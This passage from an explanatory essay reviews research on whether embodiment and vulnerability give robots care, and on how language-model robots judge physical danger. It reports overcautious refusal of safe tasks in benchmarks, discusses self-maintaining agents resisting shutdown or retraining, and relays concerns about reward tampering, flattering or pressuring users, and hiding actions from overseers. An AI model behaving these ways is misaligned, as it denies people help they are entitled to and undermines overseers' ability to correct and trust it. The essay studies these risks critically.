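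These studies show fairly well that people can know what is right and still act badly, even if their knowledge isn't always perfect. All of these people have bodies. They get hungry, they can die, and other people kept them alive when they were small. So having a body is not enough to make someone care, and studies of patients can't show whether a system without a body could care.

### From mortality to care

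Damasio is also among the scientists who have proposed building machines with something at stake. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue that a machine could come to care about others because it is vulnerable like them. Their paper presents a framework but no new experiment.

Their argument starts with mortality. When a simulated robot falls over in ordinary reinforcement learning, the program resets it, but a mortal agent can enter a state from which it can't recover. It is also part of the world it acts in, so the world can damage its sensors, its motors and the machinery it uses to make decisions. A household robot that let dust build up on its camera would find it harder to clean the camera.

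Such an agent gradually breaks down unless it maintains itself, so it needs a homeostatic drive to stay in working order. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that valence originates in this drive, as a signal of whether the agent's chances of staying in working order are improving or getting worse.

An agent can't foresee every danger, so it does well to keep many options open. Christov-Moore and colleagues measure this by empowerment, the measure of an agent's influence that Guckelsberger and Salge also used. A broken-down robot has no empowerment. An agent that maximised its empowerment over a long period should be wary of actions it can't undo, such as smashing a glass jar rather than taking off its lid.

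Finally, other agents can widen or narrow those options. Suppose Nora's robot can bring about four results by itself, which gives it two bits of empowerment. If she unlocks a storeroom for it, it can bring about eight, which gives it three bits. The robot now has a reason to keep Nora able to open the door, so it should bring her crutches if she breaks her ankle.

But it has the same reason to take her key. With the key, it could unlock the storeroom itself and have its three bits without her. The argument would then give it no reason to bring the crutches, because that reason depended on her being useful.

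Christov-Moore and colleagues propose a second route to care, meant to go deeper than the first. A vulnerable agent doesn't fully control its own parts, so it can't draw a sharp line between itself and the world. It may come to treat anything that coordinates with it reliably as part of itself, including another agent. They connect this with the way social animals quickly identify with others that mimic them or move in time with them. But this makes reliability the basis for care. A robot that treated dependable partners as part of itself might care less about Ben's small daughter, because she isn't dependable.

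Cruz reaches a similar conclusion by considering the world that agents share. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, such as counting grains of sand. Cruz accepts that this is logically possible but thinks conditions on Earth make it unlikely. He points to shared resources and the need to cooperate. He also points to the tools, writing and customs that people live among, because an agent has to learn how to behave in a culture before it can take part.

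Cruz concedes that these conditions can also lead to fighting and deception. He claims only that AI systems would be as aligned with us as people are with one another, and he points out that people routinely do immoral things. That level of alignment would not be very reassuring in a machine much more capable than any person. He also says that a system with goals too far from ours wouldn't strike us as intelligent, but a machine that broke into power stations to keep counting sand would be dangerous even if we didn't consider it intelligent.

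### Agents that share each other's hunger

In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) used simulations to test whether agents with needs will look after each other. They started from experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. In their simplest version, one agent, the Possessor, has food and the other, the Partner, can't reach any. Each has either high or low energy, and high energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at every step. At each step the Possessor either eats, which restores its own energy, or passes food, which restores the Partner's. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

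The Possessor's reward is the fall in its drive, as in the homeostatic theory described earlier. Yoshida and Man compared four versions. In one, the Possessor responded only to its own energy. In another it could also observe the Partner's energy, which they call cognitive empathy. In a third it couldn't observe the Partner, but the Partner's drive was added to its own, which they call affective empathy:

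D = D_possessor + 0.5 × D_partner

The fourth version combined observation and coupling. Each version was trained 20 times. When the Possessor responded only to its own energy, it rarely passed food, and observing the Partner's energy made no real difference. In both coupled versions, the two agents lasted much longer. The Possessor that was coupled but couldn't observe the Partner passed food very often, whether or not the Partner needed it. The Possessor with both kinds of empathy was better at passing food when the Partner was low on energy.

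The arithmetic shows why observing wasn't enough. Low energy counts as a drive of about 3.00 and high energy as 0.05. Suppose the Possessor is high and the Partner is low. If the Possessor eats, it stays high. If it passes the food, it has a 10% chance of becoming low, so for an uncoupled Possessor, passing is worth 0.29 less on average than eating over the next step. Seeing that the Partner is starving doesn't change this. With a coupling weight of 0.5, the Partner's relief adds 0.5 × 2.94, or 1.47, so passing is worth 1.18 more than eating. Counting only the next step, any weight above 0.1 would make helping worthwhile.

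Yoshida and Man found the same pattern in two more complex settings. In one, the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five squares to a trapped Partner. In the other, both agents moved around a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other brought food. Uncoupled agents didn't learn to help in the field either, although each might later need rescuing.

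Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, added a more realistic obstacle. The Possessor no longer had direct access to the Partner's energy, and saw only an outward "expression" of it, a list of five numbers. The same fixed formula turned energy into expressions in both agents. The Possessor could therefore learn how its own expressions related to its own energy and apply this to the Partner, much as someone who knows how she frowns when she's in pain might recognise pain in another person's frown. The table gives the average number of steps for which both agents survived on the row of squares:

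| What the Possessor did with the decoded expression | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observed the Partner's state | 342 | 295 |
| Was coupled to it | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

A Partner that starts at its set point and never eats lasts about 333 steps, so the Possessors in the first row evidently let it starve. Surprisingly, coupled Possessors that used a decoder with random settings (last column) kept the Partner alive much longer than uncoupled ones did, even though such a decoder estimates the Partner's energy poorly. Yoshida and Man can't explain this, but they suspect it has to do with energy being continuous here, because it didn't happen in the simplest version. The results with untrained decoders also varied a lot from run to run.

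The decoder offers some support for the idea that a similar body helps a learner, since it lets the learner interpret others without anyone labelling their feelings. But the designers made the two agents' expressions work identically. A robot that showed a low battery by flashing a light could not use that signal to interpret Nora's face, and would need labelled examples like any other software.

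### Does the coupling need a body?

Christov-Moore and colleagues cite these simulations in support of their proposal, but the results support only part of it. They show that coupling one agent's drive to another's needs can make the first agent help the second. But Yoshida and Man wrote that coupling into the reward and chose its weight of 0.5, so the results don't show that vulnerability leads to coupling. Yoshida and Man themselves conclude in their first paper that helping requires some motivation beyond each agent's own homeostasis.

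The simulations aren't a fair test of the rest of the proposal either. The run ended for both agents if the Partner starved, but this gave the Possessor little selfish reason to keep the Partner alive, because the Possessor was rewarded for reducing its drive, not for surviving. Once it had eaten, it had almost no drive left to reduce, so it lost almost no reward when the run ended, and the program then started a new run. Agents that couldn't restart, and that were rewarded for keeping their options open, might behave differently.

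In the formula, the Partner's drive produces the helping. If we deleted the Possessor's own drive, the agent would still have a reason to pass food. It would then be close to the robot that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described earlier, which wants only to serve a person. A chatbot could have a reward of that kind. Care might be harder to lose in new situations if the system also had needs of its own, but nobody has shown this.

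The system also has to be coupled to the right thing. If Nora's robot shared her hunger, it would have a strong reason to hand her a sandwich on the third day of her fast. If it were coupled to her expression instead, it might learn to make her smile without solving her problem, or to stay out of the room when she was upset. To respect her fast, it would have to be moved by what she values, and her hunger is only one part of that.

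Real animals are evidence that having a body doesn't produce care by itself. Male lions are mortal, get hungry, and rely on one another to hold a territory, but they often kill the cubs when they take over a pride. The capuchins do share food, presumably because evolution gave them some equivalent of the coupling term. A robot has no evolutionary history, so its designers would have to supply the term.

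Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that an agent can gain options in the short run by restricting others, but they think this often backfires in a changing world where mistakes are hard to undo. Agents that cooperate can pool resources and information, and so reach futures that none of them could reach alone. They compare an agent acting alone to someone on a small hill near a higher one, who has to walk down before climbing higher. The agent may likewise have to give up some options before cooperation gives it more.

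This is plausible when agents need each other about equally, and Christov-Moore and colleagues limit the claim to settings that are "sufficiently interdependent". But dependence doesn't guarantee good treatment. Farmers depend on their cows and keep them healthy, but they also decide where the cows live and when they die. And the more capable an AI system became, the less it might need us, so it could lose its reason to cooperate when we most wanted it to.

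### Would such a machine let people switch it off?

A machine that tries to stay in working order has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Researchers call a system "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Christov-Moore and colleagues want the agent to avoid states that it can't recover from and in which it has no empowerment, and a permanent shutdown is such a state. Retraining might also be a threat if it removed abilities that the agent relied on.

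They acknowledge the risk and give two replies. One is that a system powerful enough to reshape the world, but with no stake in it, may be more dangerous. That might be true, but developers could instead train a system to care about people's interests without giving it a strong interest in its own survival.

Their other reply is that vulnerable agents may be more willing to accept correction because they share our priorities. They don't explain how this would work. People share most of one another's priorities and still resist being killed, and a robot that shared Nora's wish to go on living would have learned the wrong thing from her. The reply is stronger for temporary shutdowns. If the developers always restarted the robot with its memory and abilities intact, being switched off would be more like going to sleep. But people most need an off switch when they decide a system is unsafe and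 shouldn't run again.

Christov-Moore and colleagues also hope that an agent with experience of irreversible harm would avoid drastic actions. This could be valuable, since hesitating before such actions would give people time to object. But the agent would learn to avoid losing its own options. Deleting the only copy of Nora's report would be irreversible for her and might not affect the robot's options at all. Developers could instead penalise a system for irreversible changes to things that people care about. They would still have to specify or learn which changes matter, but they would not have to make the system fear its own death.

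## What happens when values learned from text must guide action in the physical world?

Nora asks her household robot for a cup of coffee while Ben's small daughter is playing beside her chair. The robot runs on a language model trained on many warnings about scalding, so it rates scalding a child as very bad. It still has to judge whether this coffee is too hot to hand over with the child so close.

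To do that, it needs to perceive where the girl is and whether the cup is steaming. It also needs to estimate how likely she is to knock the cup and how badly the coffee would burn her. Text can supply general facts about burns. Water at 60°C can badly burn an adult in about five seconds, while water at 49°C takes several minutes, and small children burn faster. But no text records where the girl is standing now.

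Suppose a robot is deciding whether to hand someone a coffee while a girl is nearby, and it values prompt coffee at 5 and a scald at −1,000. If there is a 2% chance of spilling the coffee on her, handing it over is worth 5 − 20, or −15, so the robot should wait. If it hasn't noticed her and puts the chance at 0.1%, handing it over seems to be worth 5 − 1, or 4. A robot with good values can therefore scald a child, so when a robot causes harm, we can't blame its values until we have checked what it saw and what it expected.

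### Choosing actions the robot can carry out

In 2022, Michael Ahn and colleagues at Google built SayCan, an early system for connecting a language model to a robot. The model had read about kitchens but didn't know what this robot could do in this kitchen. SayCan therefore gave each possible action a score:

score = P(the action helps with the instruction) × P(the robot would succeed at it now)

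The language model supplied the first probability, and the robot's own learned estimates supplied the second. If someone asks the robot to clean up a spilled drink, the model might give "pick up the sponge" 0.6 and "go to the sink" 0.3. With no sponge in view, the robot might have a 0.1 chance of picking one up and a 0.9 chance of reaching the sink. Multiplying the probabilities gives scores of 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the sink, where it may find a sponge.

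On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a suitable series of actions 84% of the time and completed it 74% of the time. Without its estimates of whether each action would succeed, it chose a suitable series only about two-thirds of the time. Most of these failures had nothing to do with values. But the estimates cover only whether the robot would finish an action, not what else might happen. For example, handing Nora her coffee would score just as well if a child stood at her elbow and could be burned.

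### Danger in words and danger on video

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind built the first of its ASIMOV benchmarks. The researchers used AI models to invent risky situations from hospital injury reports and pictures of homes and offices. They also had models write rules for robots in ordinary English. What a robot should do depends heavily on context. For example, a demolition robot may pick up a chainsaw to cut the leg off a table, but a robot butler clearing away dinner should not.

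With the best set of rules, a model's judgements of which instructions were undesirable matched people's 84.3% of the time. Automatically amending one set to allow for exceptions raised agreement from 68.7% to 80.6%. People labelled only 1,140 of the collection's nearly three million instructions. A mismatch could come from the model misreading a picture as easily as from bad values.

The second version separates these causes better. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) based 319 written scenarios on American hospital reports, such as one of a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The largest models of September 2025 picked the most likely injury an average of 92.3% of the time. They were worse at predicting how an action would change the danger. The top models judged an action's effect correctly in 74% of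 cases, and how severe the most likely injury would then be in 66%.

The researchers also made 287 short videos of accidents about to happen. Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 percentage points less accurate at recognising risks on video than in text, and GPT-5 was 40 points less accurate. The videos didn't show the same scenarios as the text, so some of the drop may be because the video scenarios were harder. But a model's values presumably don't change when the input is video instead of text, so most of the drop looks like a failure of perception.

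In a third test, the models had to point to objects that a robot could safely handle, given limits such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg". They broke the limits in between 38.6% and 75% of cases, most often when the limit concerned the shape or type of the gripper. The word ratings described earlier also showed that language models know less about movement than about most other things. But after Jindal and colleagues trained one model further on just 200 labelled pictures, it broke the limits less often than any other model they tested. It learned about a robot's limits from descriptions and pictures, without handling any objects itself.

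Google DeepMind (2026) has since added ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests models that direct a robot through a task. According to The Robot Report, its measures include whether the models refuse unsafe actions. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu's (2026) announcement of Google's newest planning model for robots, reports significant gains in following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The model stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close and restarted it once the area was clear.

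The company ran these tests itself, and the model still has difficulty with timing. When it had to find the moment when something happened in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was off by 0.96 seconds on average. A robot that poured 40 millilitres a second and stopped that late would add an extra 38 millilitres to the cup. Nora's saucer would get wet because of a failure of perception, even though the robot's goal was to keep it dry.

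### Instructions a robot should refuse

Some failures look like failures of values. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), Andrew Hundt, Rumaisa Azeem and colleagues asked several language models how a robot should treat different people and whether it should carry out various instructions. Models labelled people described as "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "able-bodied". Some accepted instructions to take away someone's wheelchair or cane, or to threaten office workers with a kitchen knife.

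No camera or arm was involved, so the models can't have misjudged a distance. Someone who had never needed a cane might underestimate what losing one means, but disabled people have written about this at length. The prejudice probably came from text too. It isn't clear that more experience of a body would have corrected either failure, but better training data or stricter training might have.

Hundt and colleagues tested models that are now old. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 1,632 decisions, each based on an instruction and one or more pictures. Claude Opus 5.5 never agreed to carry out a harmful request as asked. GPT-6 Astra did so for 0.4% of harmful requests shown with a single picture and 1.3% of those shown with a sequence.

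Some models built for robots did much worse. RoboBrain2.0-7B went ahead with 83.5% of the harmful requests in the sequences. Its small size may explain this better than its specialisation does, but training for physical tasks evidently hasn't given it good values. Cui and colleagues were testing for physical danger, so their results don't show whether newer models still discriminate as the older ones did.

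### Recognising a danger and handling it

For most tasks, a robot has to do more than accept or refuse. In Cui and colleagues' test, it could go ahead, refuse, ask a question, or go ahead with precautions. In the sequences it could also fix a mistake itself or call for human help. An answer counted as fully correct only if the model chose the right kind of response, understood the risk, and proposed a sensible next step. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best overall results. This is where its answers first went wrong:

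| Result | Single pictures | Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong kind of response | 27.4% | 27.6% |
| Right response, risk misunderstood | 3.0% | 5.4% |
| Right response and risk, poor handling | 13.5% | 5.5% |
| Fully correct | 56.1% | 61.5% |

When it chose the right response, it usually also identified the danger correctly. Many of its wrong choices were too cautious. It refused, restricted or questioned 49% of the single-picture tasks that were safe to do straight away. If Nora's robot did this, she would often have trouble getting coffee even when there was no child in the house.

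Excessive caution could be a failure of values, if the model gives tiny risks too much weight, or of perception, if it can't tell how far away the child is. The scores don't show which. The poor handling is easier to classify because the model has already recognised the danger. When a sequence called for precautions and GPT-6 Astra had chosen the right response and understood the risk, it still proposed an inadequate next step or inadequate precautions 27% of the time. A robot that makes this kind of mistake recognises that the coffee could scald the girl but puts the cup on the edge of a low table because it has failed to predict what a child can reach.

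Training can reduce some mistakes but make others more common. When the researchers trained a small model on examples of safe decisions, its fully correct answers rose from 37% to 52% on single pictures and from 13% to 27% on sequences. But it also called for human help in 56% of the cases it could have fixed itself, up from 7%.

All of these scenes came from AI-generated video, and no robot moved. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) let models control robot arms and recorded how often they caused harm. It also counted close calls as harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. Without added safeguards, Gemini 4 Argon caused harm in 9% of 276 simulated runs, GPT-6 Astra in 11% and the weaker GPT-6 Luna in 61%. On a real arm, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each caused harm in 2 of 13 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3 and Grok 4.7 in 10. The real-arm figures are rough because each model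 had only 13 runs.

The failures had different causes. Grok 4.7 hit the table and one of the cameras, a failure of motor control. GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk directly over a power strip on its way to the right basket, a failure to plan for a possible spill. Claude Opus 5.5 put a pear on the plate of someone who had mentioned a pear allergy in the previous round, so it had the information it needed but didn't use it. It also dropped a phone into a bowl of water after being told to put "the item on the left into the water on the right". It may not have recognised the phone, or it may have recognised it and obeyed anyway, and the result alone isn't enough to tell which.

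The models also behaved differently near real people. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined tasks that involved a person. On the real arm, those two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon never managed to hand someone a small knife or move a cleaver safely around a hand. Many runs ended before the model attempted the task. Not attempting the task is safer than trying and failing, but someone who needs help with cooking would not get it.

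### Keeping a quantity within bounds

Many things people value are good only in moderation. Nora, for example, wants her coffee hot but not scalding. In *BioBlue* (2025), Roland Pihlakas and colleagues tested whether language models can respect such limits over a long series of choices. In some tasks, a model had to keep one or two quantities near a target. In others, it had to harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it, or balance two goals.

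The models often did well at first. Then, in some runs, they began pushing a quantity ever higher, or pursued one goal and neglected the other, and they usually didn't recover. The models received the numbers as text, so they didn't need to interpret a picture or predict how a cup would fall. They had apparently understood the targets, since they had met them earlier in the same run. This looks like a failure to keep acting on a goal, which is closer to the problem of motivation than to a lack of bodily knowledge.

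The models were older, and the tasks were highly simplified. A thermostat easily handles a single quantity, and an engineer could add a separate program to stop the robot from serving coffee above 60°C. Setting a limit is harder when the right one depends on the person, as it does for Nora during her fast.

### Habits that nobody mentions

People's instructions leave a lot out. If Nora asks her robot to put the shopping away, she probably won't explain that she keeps eggs in the pantry. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models could learn such preferences by watching. They programmed 290 preferences into a household simulation, including where to store things and which job to do first. A model saw three examples of someone's behaviour, then got a vague instruction in a new room. The revised study includes models from 2026.

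GPT-5.5 identified 85% of the preferences from a written log of each action, and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 58% from video. Their scores fell to 50% and 23% without any examples, so both had learned something about the particular person. The text and video scores come from different models, but the gap fits the ASIMOV results, where the same models also did worse on video.

Xu and colleagues also measured how many steps in a model's plan someone would have to add, remove or replace to match the correct plan. For preferences about where and how to handle things, the correct plans averaged 15.8 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans needed 8.7 corrections when it planned straight from the videos, 4.3 when it first had to put the preference into words, and 0.2 when the researchers told it the preference, so its main difficulty was working out from the video what the person wanted. For preferences about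 the order of jobs, its plans still needed about 10 corrections in roughly 36 steps when it was told the preference, so it also had trouble planning long tasks.

Words helped the models apply a preference learned in one room to another, because "wash fruit before cutting it" doesn't mention the kitchen's colour. Some of the video models seemed to tie what they learned to the room where they saw it. The result partly supports the claim about the data, since the instruction didn't include the preference and the models had to learn it from behaviour, although a sentence from Nora stating the preference would have been better than the video.

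The simulated people also always followed their preferences, unlike Nora when she stays late at work, so real behaviour would be harder to learn from.

### Learning from someone with a different body

Suppose Nora clears crumbs off the table by sweeping them into her palm. A robot with a two-fingered gripper has no palm to catch them, so if it copied her movements exactly, it would push the crumbs onto the floor. It needs to learn what she was trying to achieve and find its own way to do it.

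Kevin Zakka and colleagues developed a method for this in *XIRL* (2021). They used videos of agents with different bodies doing the same job, which was to push blocks into a target area. An agent shaped like a long stick could sweep all the blocks in at once, while one with a gripper had to move them individually. The researchers trained a neural network to turn each frame into a list of numbers, so that frames from the same stage of the job got similar numbers whatever body appeared in them. The reward for a new agent in situation s was then:

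r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

Here φ(s) is the network's list for the current frame, g is the average list for the final frames of the videos, and κ sets the scale. The reward rises as the scene comes closer to looking finished. Agents with bodies that hadn't appeared in the videos could learn the job from this reward by trial and error.

The method assumes that the people or agents in the videos finished the job properly. Connor Mattson and colleagues (2024) found that such methods struggle when some demonstrations are poor, and studied how human feedback could help. More recently, The Robot Report reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 can adapt to a new two-armed robot with typically fewer than 200 examples. This transfers movement skills from one robot to another, but doesn't infer what a person wants.

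These results count against the strong claim that a learner needs a body like ours. Still, having a different body can mislead a robot. Suppose Nora wraps a napkin around a hot cup before passing it to someone. To a robot with a heatproof metal gripper, the napkin might look like an unnecessary step towards the same result. To learn why the napkin matters, the robot has to represent Nora's skin, which it can't learn about from its own gripper.

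### Learning from consequences

David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. Developers usually train language models on what Silver and Sutton call human prejudgement, in which a person rates an answer before anybody has tried it. A rater might prefer one cake recipe to another without baking either, whereas Silver and Sutton would rather have someone taste the cakes. They think a system trained on prejudgement can't discover better ideas if its raters don't recognise them as better.

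Rafiee and Sutton make a related point with an example from Mariel Goddu and colleagues (2024). A system that has watched many traffic lights can predict that yellow comes before red, but it can't infer from this how to stop the traffic when the light breaks. Similarly, a robot that had watched thousands of people carry coffee might not respond correctly when the cup began to slip.

Experience would help most where a robot fails to predict physical events. Nora's robot could practise with lukewarm water and a doll, and learn how often a cup tips when something bumps the table. It should not learn about scalding by scalding someone, and it doesn't need to, because the hospital reports behind the ASIMOV benchmarks are written records of harm people have already suffered.

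Silver and Sutton suggest basing such a system's reward on measurements from the world, with the user guiding how the system combines them. If a user wanted to get fitter, the reward might depend on their heart rate, sleep and daily steps. If they became unhappy with the results, their feedback would change the reward.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied the same year that this leaves the hardest problem unsolved. A system can learn from consequences how to get more reward, but somebody still has to choose a reward that gives it good goals. A system rewarded for Nora's step count might tamper with the counter. One rewarded for her satisfaction could flatter or pressure her into saying she was satisfied. Letting her correct the reward helps only while she can see what the system is doing, and a very capable system might have reason to hide that from her.

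Byrnes thinks people care about one another partly because of innate social drives in their brains, and that researchers should work out how those drives operate before building systems that learn this way. The homeostatic agents described earlier fit his objection, since they looked after their partners only when their designers wrote the partners' needs into the reward. Silver and Sutton could answer that current robots aren't capable enough to deceive their users so effectively, and that users can correct small mistakes as they appear. Relying on users' corrections is reasonable for a robot that spills coffee, but it gives much less protection against a system that can predict which mistakes Nora will notice.
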